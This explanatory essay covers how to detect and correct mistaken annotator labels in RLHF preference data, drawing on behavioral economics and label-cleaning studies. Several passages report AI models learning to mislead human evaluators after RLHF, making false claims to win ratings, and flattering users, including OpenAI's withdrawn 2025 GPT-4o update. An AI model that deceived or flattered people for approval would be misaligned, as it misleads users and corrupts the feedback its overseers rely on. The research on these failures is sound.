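People can sometimes identify their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked laboratory participants which rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

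This gives a developer a better way to deal with a cycle in an annotator's labels than dropping one of them arbitrarily. The annotator can look at the labels together and say which answer she misread, or that she stands by all of them.

Her revision is stronger evidence of a mistake than the cycle itself, although she may change a label just because someone told her it doesn't fit. The method also finds only mistakes that break a rule, so it misses an annotator who always overlooks the damage to a customer's credit record.

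### Asking people how sure they are

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people how sure they were that their decisions were the best ones for them. This uncertainty is different from the risk in a lottery. Someone can know that a ticket has a 10% chance of winning $20 and still be unsure how much she would pay for it.

People who were less sure responded less to changes in the odds. They tended to pay too much for unlikely prizes and too little for likely ones, as if all probabilities were closer to the middle. Making the problem more complicated had a similar effect. Economists had often explained such behavior as liking or disliking certain kinds of risk, but Enke and Graeber's results suggest that some of it comes from people not knowing how to value their options.

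A developer could easily add this question to a labeling task. If annotators say they are unsure about long legal answers but not about short ones, the developer has reason to suspect that they don't understand the long ones. Uncertainty about a single label is harder to interpret, because the annotator may not have followed the answers, or may have followed both and found them almost equally good.

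The question also misses people who are wrong without realizing it. Someone who thinks that $10 at 6% a day grows to $19 may be completely sure of her valuation. A paired description can expose that mistake, because she would pay more for the same payoff when it is stated as $24.

### Comparing two displays

With paired descriptions, the researcher has to decide which description is clear. In *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, Caplin and Martin (2020) instead treat a frame as something that affects how much people learn about their options, and ask when choice data show that one frame leads to better decisions than another.

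Such a comparison can work without assuming what people want. For example, annotators might have to accept or reject answers whose accuracy the developer has already checked. Some would see only the answer, and others would also see its sources.

| Display | Accept when accurate | Accept when inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| With sources | 80% | 30% |
| Answer alone | 60% | 45% |

An annotator who sees the sources could reproduce the results in the second row by following her own judgment 30% of the time and accepting 51% of the remaining answers at random. She would then accept 60% of accurate answers and 45% of inaccurate ones. She could have done this but didn't, so if she makes good use of what she learns, the display with sources must serve her purposes at least as well. This holds whether she cares more about rejecting bad answers or accepting good ones.

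Sometimes neither of two displays is clearly better. If a third display led annotators to accept 95% of accurate answers and 50% of inaccurate ones, they would accept more of both than with the display with sources. Which display is better would then depend on how bad it is to reject an accurate answer compared with accepting an inaccurate one.

The argument holds only if people use what they learn sensibly, so it fails if a display leads them to misread the facts in the same way. The developer must also know which answers are accurate, which is possible for a sample of factual questions but not for questions of taste. The advantage is that the developer can test whether a supposedly clear display helps.

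### Judging advice before and after the outcome

The most natural way to describe many chatbot answers clearly is to say what happens to someone who follows the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are rating their own prediction of where it will lead. The chatbot can influence that prediction. A shopping assistant that wrongly says a television has a feature the customer needs will get a good rating if she hasn't tried the television yet, and training on this rating will encourage more false claims.

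Liang and colleagues therefore show evaluators a plausible simulated outcome before asking for feedback. They tested this with chatbots that helped people shop, choose restaurants or select online courses. Chatbots trained on immediate feedback could become seriously misaligned with what users needed. Training on feedback given after evaluators saw simulated outcomes produced substantially better results, including when people evaluated the chatbots.

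Having evaluators judge the same advice with and without knowing its consequences comes close to the paired-description method. When a customer lowers her rating after learning that the television lacks a feature she wanted, the obvious explanation is that she had misunderstood what she was getting. This is stronger evidence of misunderstanding than a rating that changes after rewording, because she has learned that she had a specific fact wrong.

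A customer may also rate a restaurant lower after eating there because of something nobody could have known when she chose it, such as a change of chef that morning. That lower rating doesn't show that she misunderstood her options.

Good advice can also turn out badly. Suppose negotiating a cancellation fee works 70% of the time. An evaluator who sees only one simulated outcome has a 30% chance of seeing it fail, and may then rate the advice lower because of bad luck. Showing her several outcomes, or stating how likely each one is, would help her judge the advice more fairly.

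Annotators can also be wrong about the AI itself. Suppose a coding assistant offers either to rewrite a program or to make a small repair. An annotator who thinks the assistant is very capable may prefer the rewrite, while one who expects errors may prefer the repair, even though both want the same result. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. In simulations, assuming that the agent would act perfectly often made training worse.

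These results show that a false belief about the AI can change a label, but not how many annotators have such beliefs in ordinary labeling work. A developer could measure this by asking annotators what they expect the assistant to do successfully and comparing their answers with its record on similar tasks.

Mistakes are easiest to count when a question has a right answer, because someone who marks a wrong answer as correct has clearly misjudged it, whatever her tastes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators accepted a larger share of a model's wrong answers after RLHF, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming problems.

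### Why people rate flattering answers highly

Flattery is harder to classify because people may knowingly enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, flattering answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

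The ratings show that participants like such answers, but the effects on their relationships suggest that the answers may harm them. Harm alone doesn't prove that participants mistook the answers for impartial advice.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of such a mistake in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with their political views to chatbots that challenged them. They also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This belief about the answers was mistaken, because the agreeable chatbots presented the facts one-sidedly.

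The experiments also suggest that people had more than one reason for their preference. The one-sided facts made participants' views more extreme, while the validation made the conversations enjoyable. Someone who enjoys having her views confirmed might choose the same chatbot even after learning it is biased. The mistaken belief is therefore good evidence of misunderstanding, but it doesn't show how many people would have chosen differently without it.

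A developer that trains on approval without knowing the reasons for it can end up with a model that flatters users, as OpenAI did in 2025. That April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the flattery was excessive. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests with a small group of users had looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

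OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. But no one can tell from the ratings alone how many users believed the praise they received and how many only wanted to be cheered up.

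## What to do when well-understood choices still conflict

After a developer removes labels that rest on misunderstandings, some of the remaining labels may still contradict each other. For example, an annotator might describe two answers correctly and still prefer whichever comes first. Economists have two main ways of handling such conflicts. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep only the rankings that a person's choices never contradict. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study a whole group and infer its preferences from the people who choose the same option however the options are presented. A developer who adopts either approach must still decide how a conflict should affect the reward model's scores.

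### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation by the set of options on offer, X, and the frame, d. They leave out situations in which the person misunderstood her options. For the rest, they define the unambiguous choice relation, written P*:

x P* y if the person never chooses y in any situation (X, d) where X contains both x and y

A can rank above B even if the labeler doesn't choose A. If she picks C when A, B and C appear together, that ranking can still hold, but a single choice of B would remove it.

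Bernheim gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. If she understands the object in every frame, he concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, without looking for a true figure in between. Selling it to her for $2 would make her better off, selling it for $6 would make her worse off, and the effect of selling it for $4 is ambiguous. If new evidence showed that she had misunderstood the object whenever she asked for more than $4, the upper limit would fall to $4.

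Bernheim proves that P* is the only ranking rule that meets three requirements. The rule must not produce cycles. It must rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. And if she does choose y from some set, it must not rank another option in that set above y. A rule that meets these requirements has to include every ranking in P*. It can't add any others, because whenever P* doesn't rank x above y, she has chosen y from a set that includes x.

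P* has no cycles. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A, and the person could choose among all three. She couldn't choose B with A available, C with B available, or A with C available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something, so there can be no such cycle.

This argument applies only when all three answers are offered together, which preference data often lack. An annotator who judges only pairs can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and P* will then contain the same cycle. Asking her to pick the best of the three would remove it. If she picks A, P* no longer ranks C above A, because she has chosen A with C available. P* still ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked relative to each other. The developer has broken the cycle without guessing which label was wrong.

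Never overruling a choice leaves some pairs of options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who chooses strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. P* doesn't rank strawberry jam against taking nothing, because either choice could better reflect what she wants.

Such gaps may be uncommon. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) reports on two methods that, like P*, assume no model of how people decide. In standard laboratory and field data, these methods typically left little ambiguity about what a person should select from each set of options. Preference data with many labels on each pair could leave more ambiguity, since each extra label may conflict with the others.

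### When one slip removes a ranking

P* is fragile because a single contrary choice removes a ranking. Suppose an annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and A's score is 2 higher than B's, so she picks A 88% of the time. The chance that she has never picked B is 28% after ten labels and 8% after twenty. As the developer collects more labels, the evidence that she prefers A gets stronger, but P* becomes less likely to rank A above B.

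Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* comes close to the standard ranking when people always choose something close to the best option. This result covers small mistakes, however frequent, but not large ones, even if they are rare. If an annotator picks a terrible answer over a better one just once in a thousand labels, P* no longer ranks the better answer above it.

They also consider ignoring exceptions when someone usually chooses x over y and rarely chooses y over x. But developers would have to decide how to count. A researcher can invent any number of trivially different frames, and counting frames may give a different result from counting how often people encounter each one. The rare frame may also be the most informative. If nine displays put the warning about credit records where it is easy to miss and a tenth puts it at the top, the choice under the tenth deserves the most weight. This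 is less of a danger once the developer has removed labels based on misunderstandings.

A cut-off can also bring cycles back. If an annotator uses the three rankings in the example of Condorcet's paradox equally often, each preference in the cycle holds two-thirds of the time. A rule that ranks one answer above another when it is preferred at least 60% of the time would therefore reproduce the cycle.

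A statistical test gives the developer a better reason to choose a particular cut-off. Suppose an annotator gets 10% of labels wrong on pairs where one answer is obviously better. If she labels another pair 20 times and chooses B over A twice, that is the average number slips alone would produce, so A can stay ranked above B. Slips alone would produce seven or more votes for B only about 0.2% of the time, so seven votes probably reflect a real conflict. But people may slip more often on difficult pairs, and the test would then find too many conflicts.

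Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index selects the ranking that overrules the fewest choices, so it needs no cut-off. It ranks A above B whether the votes are 99 to 1 or 51 to 49 in A's favor, though leaving the answers unranked seems more sensible in the second case.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one underlying ranking and that some mental process distorts it differently in different circumstances. They show how to recover the ranking when that process is satisficing, in which people settle for a good enough option, and when it is small errors of assessment.

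A model of this kind can recover more of an annotator's true ranking than P* does. Suppose a display can swap at most one pair of neighboring answers in her true ranking. She ranks three answers B, A, C under one display and A, C, B under another. P* ranks A above C but leaves the other two pairs unranked, because the displays conflict on them. But A, B, C is the only ranking within one swap of both, so it must be her true ranking, even though she never gave it. If displays could cause more swaps, other rankings would fit too.

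Manzini and Mariotti have also argued for starting from a model of how people decide. Bernheim objects that many models can explain the same choices and that there may be no underlying ranking to recover. He cites a proof by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti that people who choose by working through a checklist satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, so consistent choices can come from a simple procedure.

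P* can also rank options when it shouldn't. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe a person who gains 1 from drinking alcohol and loses 2 from being drunk. He decides as if drinking wouldn't change his state, so he always drinks and ends up at −1, when he could have stayed sober at 0. His choices never conflict, so P* ranks drinking first. To avoid this, an economist must exclude his choices as misunderstood before applying P*.

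### Inferring preferences from consistent choosers

Most annotators see a pair of answers in only one order, so a developer can't tell which of them would have switched. Goldin and Reck show how to work out what the consistent choosers prefer from the totals alone. They make four assumptions:

- What a person prefers doesn't depend on the frame.
- The frame she sees is unrelated to what she would choose, as when a computer assigns it at random.
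- If she would make the same choice in both frames, she prefers what she chooses.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare answers A and B, and half see A first while the other half see B first. A gets 70% of the votes when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Coming first can only help an answer, so the 50% who pick A when it comes second would also pick it when it comes first. By the same reasoning, the 30% who pick B when A comes first would always pick B. The remaining 20% choose whichever answer comes first.

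Of the 80% who are consistent, 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, prefer A. With F for A's share of the votes when it comes first and S for its share when it comes second, the formula is

share of consistent choosers who prefer A = S / (S + 1 − F)

S and F come from different people, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

Mixing the two orders and pooling the labels gives A only 60% of the votes, because the annotators who follow the order split evenly between the answers. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would score A 0.41 above B, compared with 0.51 if it were trained only on the consistent choosers' labels. Goldin and Reck point out that the same shift toward an even split could change the outcome of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority.

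A developer could train on the consistent choosers by keeping only the labels in which the annotator picked the second answer. That leaves 250 votes for A and 150 for B, which is 62.5% for A. But it discards 600 labels, of which 400 come from consistent annotators who saw their preferred answer first. Giving the pair a target of 62.5% uses the information in all 1,000 labels.

The order may also push some annotators toward the second answer. Suppose 10% always pick it, perhaps because they remember it better. Then only 40% always choose A and 20% always choose B, so A is the choice of two-thirds of those who always choose the same answer. The formula still gives 62.5%, because it counts half of the people who always pick the second answer as always choosing A and the other half as always choosing B. This error always pulls the result toward 50%, so 62.5% is a lower limit on A's share.

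Between 50% and 70% of the whole population prefers A. The share is 50% if everyone who follows the order prefers B, and 70% if they all prefer A. Without the assumption that the order pushes everyone in the same direction, the range widens to between 20% and 100%. Most annotators could then prefer B even though B never gets more than half the votes in either order. However, if people who follow the order have no real preference, there is nothing more to learn about them, and the final answer is 62.5%.

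The method corrects only for the frame the developer varied, so a misreading that persists in both orders still counts as a preference.

### Pension enrollment and the choice of sample

Goldin and Reck applied the method to employees' decisions about a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan run by an employer. In 1998, a large health care and insurance firm switched from enrolling new employees only if they signed up to enrolling them unless they opted out. Enrollment was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one. Assuming no one chose an option because it wasn't the default, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll.

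The share of all employees who preferred to enroll is less certain, and estimates depend on what one assumes about those who followed the default.

| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| The default may push people either way | 35.0% to 100% |
| The default pushes one way only | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, consistent employees are at least as keen to enroll as the rest | 49.1% to 77.7% |
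| Also, consistent and inconsistent employees with the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences | about 75% |
| Also, employees resist the default when enough is at stake for them | about 69% |

Each of the last three rows adds its assumption to the one-way push, not to the row above.

Higher-paid employees were overrepresented among consistent choosers. Employees paid more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those paid less than $20,000 and, among consistent choosers, about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. To get the 75% estimate, Goldin and Reck calculated the share of consistent choosers who preferred enrolling in each group of similar employees, then weighted each group by its share of the workforce.

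Goldin and Reck also found that groups with a stronger preference for enrolling had more members still at the firm after two years, when employees gained the right to keep the employer's contributions. This makes sense if people who expected to leave soon had good reason not to enroll. But Goldin and Reck acknowledge that impatience could also explain some of the reluctance to enroll among young, low-paid employees. If so, even these employees' consistent choices might be mistaken.

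A consistency filter can distort preference labels in the same way. This might happen if the annotators who rate harm more consistently also rate it more harshly. Suppose half the annotators in the order example are experienced and half are new. Experienced annotators choose A 80% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. New annotators choose it 60% and 30% of the time. The overall figures are still 70% and 50%, but 78% of consistent experienced annotators choose A, compared with 43% of consistent new ones. The 62.5% figure overweights experienced annotators because more of them are consistent. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 60%.

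This adjustment assumes that, within each group, the people who follow the order have the same preferences as those who don't. That could be wrong if annotators resist the order only when they feel strongly. If A's supporters care more than B's, a larger share of them will choose consistently, even among people with the same experience.

A developer can learn more by changing how easily the order sways people. Goldin and Reck suggest several ways to do this, including varying the time pressure. Suppose some randomly selected annotators get extra time, and A's share becomes 62% when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. Now 52% always choose A and 38% always choose B. The extra time has made another 10% of annotators consistent, and only 20% of them prefer A, compared with 62.5% of those who were consistent without it. The originally consistent annotators were therefore a poor guide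 to the newly consistent ones. The possible share of the whole population that prefers A also narrows, to between 52% and 62%. These conclusions assume that extra time doesn't change anyone's preference or make anyone less consistent.

### Dropping a conflict or training toward a tie

Suppose an annotator prefers A in one order and B in the other. A developer can drop both labels or give the pair a target of one half, which tells the reward model to predict an even split. The loss function shows how these differ. Let d be A's score minus B's, let σ(d) be the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A, and let t be the target, which is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. Then

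loss = −t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(d))

gradient with respect to d = σ(d) − t

Training lowers d when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. The table shows what happens when other comparisons have already put A two points above B.

| Treatment of the pair | Gradient at d = 2 | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for A | −0.12 | Raises it slightly |
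| One vote for B | 0.88 | Lowers it strongly |
| Target of one half | 0.38 | Lowers it |
| Dropped | 0 | None |

With a target of one half, the gradient is zero only when the scores are equal, so training on the pair always pulls them together. Dropping the pair lets other comparisons determine the score difference d. Leaving both conflicting labels in the data already trains the model toward a tie, because their gradients add up to 2 × (σ(d) − ½), the same as for a target of one half with double weight.

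Giving a conflicted pair a target of one half can also change how the reward model scores other answers. Suppose annotators prefer A to C 88% of the time and are evenly split between B and C. If the developer drops the conflicted pair, A and B, the reward model scores A 2 points above both B and C. If the developer instead gives that pair a target of one half and weights all three pairs equally, the model scores A only 0.54 above B and 1.09 above C. It also scores B 0.54 above C, even though annotators were evenly split between them.

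Whether an annotator's switch is an error depends on why she switched. If her choices vary at random because the answers are nearly equal, her two labels are evidence that the scores are close, and the developer should keep both. If she picks the first answer regardless of how good it is, her labels contain no evidence about quality, and the developer should drop them.

She may also switch because each answer is better in a different way. A target of one half is then misleading because it treats the answers as equally good, when she may have no ranking between them. The person who values an object at $3 to $5 sometimes prefers it to $4 and sometimes doesn't. If it were worth exactly $4 to her, she would always take $4.10 instead. But in the frame where she asks for $5, she turns down $4.10 too.

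A developer can test whether an even split between two answers means they are tied by improving one of them. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, and 95% prefer an improved version of B to the original. If A and B had equal scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95% would also prefer the improved B to A. If annotators still split evenly between A and the improved B, then A and B were not simply tied. Dropping the original pair from the training data avoids pulling their scores together, but the reward model will still rank them because it gives each answer a single number.

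### Letting annotators declare a tie

Annotators can report a tie themselves if the interface allows it. In 1970, Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry formula to cover this:

P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

The number ν controls how common ties are, and a developer can estimate it from the data. For any given ν, ties are most likely when the scores are equal. The table compares three ways of fitting the difference between A and B for two sets of votes, with ν set to 1.22.

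| Votes for A, tie, B | Ties dropped | Ties as half votes | Davidson's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| 30%, 65%, 5% | 1.79 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

A beats B six to one in both sets of votes, so dropping ties gives the same difference for each and ignores the many annotators in the second row who saw no difference. Counting ties as half votes shrinks the difference even in the first row, where 30% of the votes are ties, the share that Davidson's formula predicts for answers 1.79 apart. Davidson's formula shrinks the difference only when ties are more common than it predicts.

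An annotator who switched may have had a definite preference each time, or may have been unable to compare the answers, so a developer shouldn't assume that she would have declared a tie. Separate options for "equally good" and "can't compare", like those Christiano and colleagues offered, let a developer train toward equal scores only when the annotator has said the answers are equal.

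## How preference data sets are cleaned automatically

The tests described so far need repeated judgments, two presentations of the same answers, or some record of what the annotator understood. Most preference data sets contain only a prompt, two answers and one label for each comparison. Developers can still clean such a data set by asking another model whether it agrees with each label, or by applying rules of thumb about the text. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 such methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench.

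### What the filters test

The simplest filter uses a chatbot to check each label. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o reads the prompt and the two answers in random order and scores each answer from 1 to 10, considering qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness. If the rejected answer scores higher, the filter treats the label as wrong. Checking the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used data set, costs about $350.

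A reward-gap filter trains a reward model on the same labels that it will clean, then calculates for each label

reward gap = score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer

A negative gap means that the reward model, trained on all the labels, scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. Yeh and Li average the gaps from eight reward models and treat the labels with the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of averages as wrong, so their filter can also flag labels with small positive gaps.

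This method assumes that most labels on similar pairs are right. In the phone-contract example, 60% of annotators overlook the credit record, so 576 of 1,000 votes go to answer B and the reward model scores B above A. A filter that drops votes with a negative gap would then remove all 424 votes for A, including 352 from annotators who understood both answers. If random slips had flipped 20% of the labels instead, the reward model would score A above B, and the same filter would remove the 27% of votes that went to B.

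A voting filter checks labels against outside reward models. Yeh and Li used six high-scoring models published by other developers. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. A majority vote requires at least four models, and a unanimous vote requires all six. A misreading in the data set can't affect these votes directly, but the models may have learned the same misreading elsewhere.

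Two of the heuristic filters use only the prompts, not the answers or the label. They use a language model to tag each prompt by its content, then keep 6,000 prompts, either those with the most tags or those that add new tags to the collection. Three others measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict an answer. If it doesn't help at all, the answer may have little to do with the prompt.

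### Results on four data sets

Crowdworkers labeled two of the benchmark's data sets, Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, and people and AI together labeled PKU-SafeRLHF. For the main results, Yeh and Li trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on each cleaned data set by direct preference optimization. This method needs no reward model, so the benchmark evaluates the trained chatbots rather than reward models.

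It scores them in two ways. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the new chatbot's answer at least as good as the answer from a chatbot trained on the original data. The average reward is the mean score that the new chatbot's answers get from a reward model that was not used in the filtering.

| Filter (average reward) | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
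|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep prompts with most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

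Removing labels by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four data sets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the average reward by a third, while removing only the labels that all six models rejected roughly halved it. Yeh and Li don't explain this difference, which is surprising because the unanimously rejected labels are a subset of those rejected by a majority and should be the most certain errors.

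Some of the variation is probably chance. When the reward-gap filter removed the lowest 10% of labels from HelpSteer2, the average reward fell from 6.51 to 5.66, but when it removed the lowest 20%, which includes the same labels, the average was 6.53. If a single training run can be off by that much, differences of a few tenths in the table mean little. The benchmark also reports the reward-gap filter at the removal rate that worked best on each data set, which gives that filter an advantage over filters that were tried only once.

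On Anthropic-HH, the tag filter keeps only 6,000 prompts from a data set of 160,800 comparisons, but it raises the average reward from 6.00 to 6.72. The filter doesn't use the labels, so the gain can't come from recognizing wrong ones. It may come from better prompts, or smaller data sets may suit this training setup. Separating these explanations would require a random sample of the same size, but Yeh and Li compare their filters only with the full data.

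The two measures often give conflicting results. On UltraFeedback, all 13 filters have win-tie rates of at least 58%, but ten of them lower the average reward. One reason is that a tie counts in the new chatbot's favor. If two chatbots were equally good and tied on a fifth of the prompts, the win-tie rate would be 60%. With only 200 prompts, chance can also move the rate by about seven points either way.

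### Removing, flipping and changing the training method

Five of the 13 methods flip suspect labels instead of removing them. Removal gave a higher average reward than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons, which tested each of the five methods against its removal version on the four data sets. Yeh and Li explain that flipping helps only when the annotator picked the wrong answer. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), a qualitative study of Anthropic-HH, had identified six sources of unreliable labels, including pairs in which both answers give harmful advice and annotators who agree about an answer's faults but not about how serious they are. If both answers are harmful, flipping the label only teaches the chatbot to prefer the other harmful answer.

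Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them made them wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that ratings of greetings were unstable, so the vote may be flagging prompts that give annotators little reason to prefer either answer. Removing these prompts is reasonable, but it is different from correcting wrong labels.

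Yeh and Li also read Anthropic-HH comparisons on which GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed, and found that the two answers were usually of similar quality. They suggest that when both answers are harmful, GPT-4o keeps the label about half the time, whereas the six models split their votes and are more likely to remove it. But if each of the six voted at random, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time, so the majority vote would keep more of these labels than GPT-4o does. Something else must explain the majority vote's advantage, such as the six models' preferences agreeing with those of the reward model that scores the result.

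Removal by majority vote also worked with other training methods, raising the average reward in 26 of 28 tests of seven alternatives to direct preference optimization. In one of the two exceptions, on HelpSteer2, the average reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31 even though the win-tie rate was 70.5%.

Results for other base models depend more on the data. Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with four models from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families, with about one to seven billion parameters. Majority-vote removal raised the average reward for all four models on both Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the average reward in only three of eight tests, in one case by just 0.004. The tag filter was less reliable, and its win-tie rate with Phi-2 on Anthropic-HH was only 39.5%.

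### Dropping pairs with small gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, propose a filter that ignores which answer the annotator chose. Their Preference Difference is the size of the reward gap without its sign:

Preference Difference = |score of one answer − score of the other|

The developer trains a reward model on all the labels, ranks the pairs by the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, keeps the pairs with the largest gaps, and trains again. This removes pairs that the first model scores almost equally, but it doesn't remove suspected mistakes, since a label that contradicts the model is kept if the gap is large.

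Lin and colleagues argue that a single label misrepresents people's preferences when they are closely divided. If 60% of people prefer A, a single label for A trains the reward model as if everyone did. Estimating the true share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence can take up to 97 labels per pair, so they instead drop the pairs whose single labels misrepresent preferences most.

Their derivation compares the loss from one label for A with the loss from the true share of votes, p. If d is again A's score minus B's, the two losses differ by

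(1 − p) × d

Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with high p are best, but they average the two factors separately. The factors are linked, because a reward model that fits well gives closely matched answers a small d. When p follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference is zero for tied answers, so by this measure tied pairs do no harm. The difference peaks at 0.28 when d is about 1.3 and falls to 0.14 when d is 3.

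The gradient supports their conclusion better. A single label for A makes the gradient on the score difference too large by 1 − p, and this error is largest when people are evenly split. But some labels on similar pairs will go to A and others to B, so these errors cancel out. The derivation also assumes that p is at least one half, meaning that the recorded choice is the one most people would make, which is false for the misread phone-contract answer.

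In their experiments on Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 compared each chatbot's answers with those that annotators had chosen.

| Chatbot | All labels | Best random sample | Best filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The filtered sets kept between 40% and 60% of the labels. Lin and colleagues also trained on random samples, so the gain can't come only from using less data. But on held-out human labels, reward models trained on filtered data were about as accurate as those trained on random samples, though more confident. Lin and colleagues count this as an improvement in "calibrated accuracy". More confidence without more accuracy isn't obviously better, so the evidence for the filter is GPT-4's evaluation of the chatbots.

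Reward models trained only on the pairs with the smallest gaps were right less than half the time. This is the best evidence that labels with small gaps are poor training data, at least when a reward model is trained on nothing else.

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

Two methods from 2026 build the filter or correction into training. Both use optimal transport, a mathematical way to match two collections of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Both work on ratings of single answers as good or bad, so a developer would have to adapt them to preference labels.

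Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, call their method SelectiveRM. It matches each recorded rating to one of the reward model's predictions, possibly a prediction for a different answer. The cost of a match is

cost = distance between the two texts + mismatch between rating and prediction

Distance here means difference in meaning, which the method measures with embeddings. Ordinary training fits the reward model to every rating. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the ratings and leaves out the ones that are hardest to match. If the developer expects 20% of ratings to be wrong, the share is 80%.

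The method assumes that a sound rating agrees with ratings of similar texts. Suppose a data set contains ten similar answers that advise a customer to stop paying, and annotators rated nine bad and one good. The good rating is hard to match with the others, so SelectiveRM is likely to leave it out. But if most annotators had overlooked the credit record and rated nine of the answers good, the one bad rating would be correct. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when errors resemble the systematic patterns of sound labels, but they mention this only for adversarial settings.

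They tested the method by flipping 20% of the ratings in three data sets and comparing the reward model's predictions with unaltered ratings. The method had a lower mean squared error than ordinary training on all three: 0.063 instead of 0.083 on HelpSteer, an earlier relative of HelpSteer2, and 0.057 instead of 0.089 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The reduction was smaller on UltraFeedback, from 0.120 to 0.107.

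The second method needs a small set of ratings that the developer trusts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that an annotator would call it bad if it were good, and ν, the chance that an annotator would call it good if it were bad. With 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one, the corrected rating is

corrected rating = (rating − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

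The method adjusts the estimates of μ and ν until the corrected ratings and their texts together resemble the trusted set as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with a loss that makes the same correction.

This can work even when most annotators are wrong. Suppose an answer is bad but 60% of annotators call it good, and μ is 10%. Each good rating then counts as 1.33 and each bad rating as −2. With 100 annotators, the total is 60 × 1.33 − 40 × 2 ≈ 0, the right value for a bad answer. But the correction depends heavily on the estimates of μ and ν. It becomes unstable as their sum approaches 100%, and the trusted set must include the kind of answer that annotators misread.

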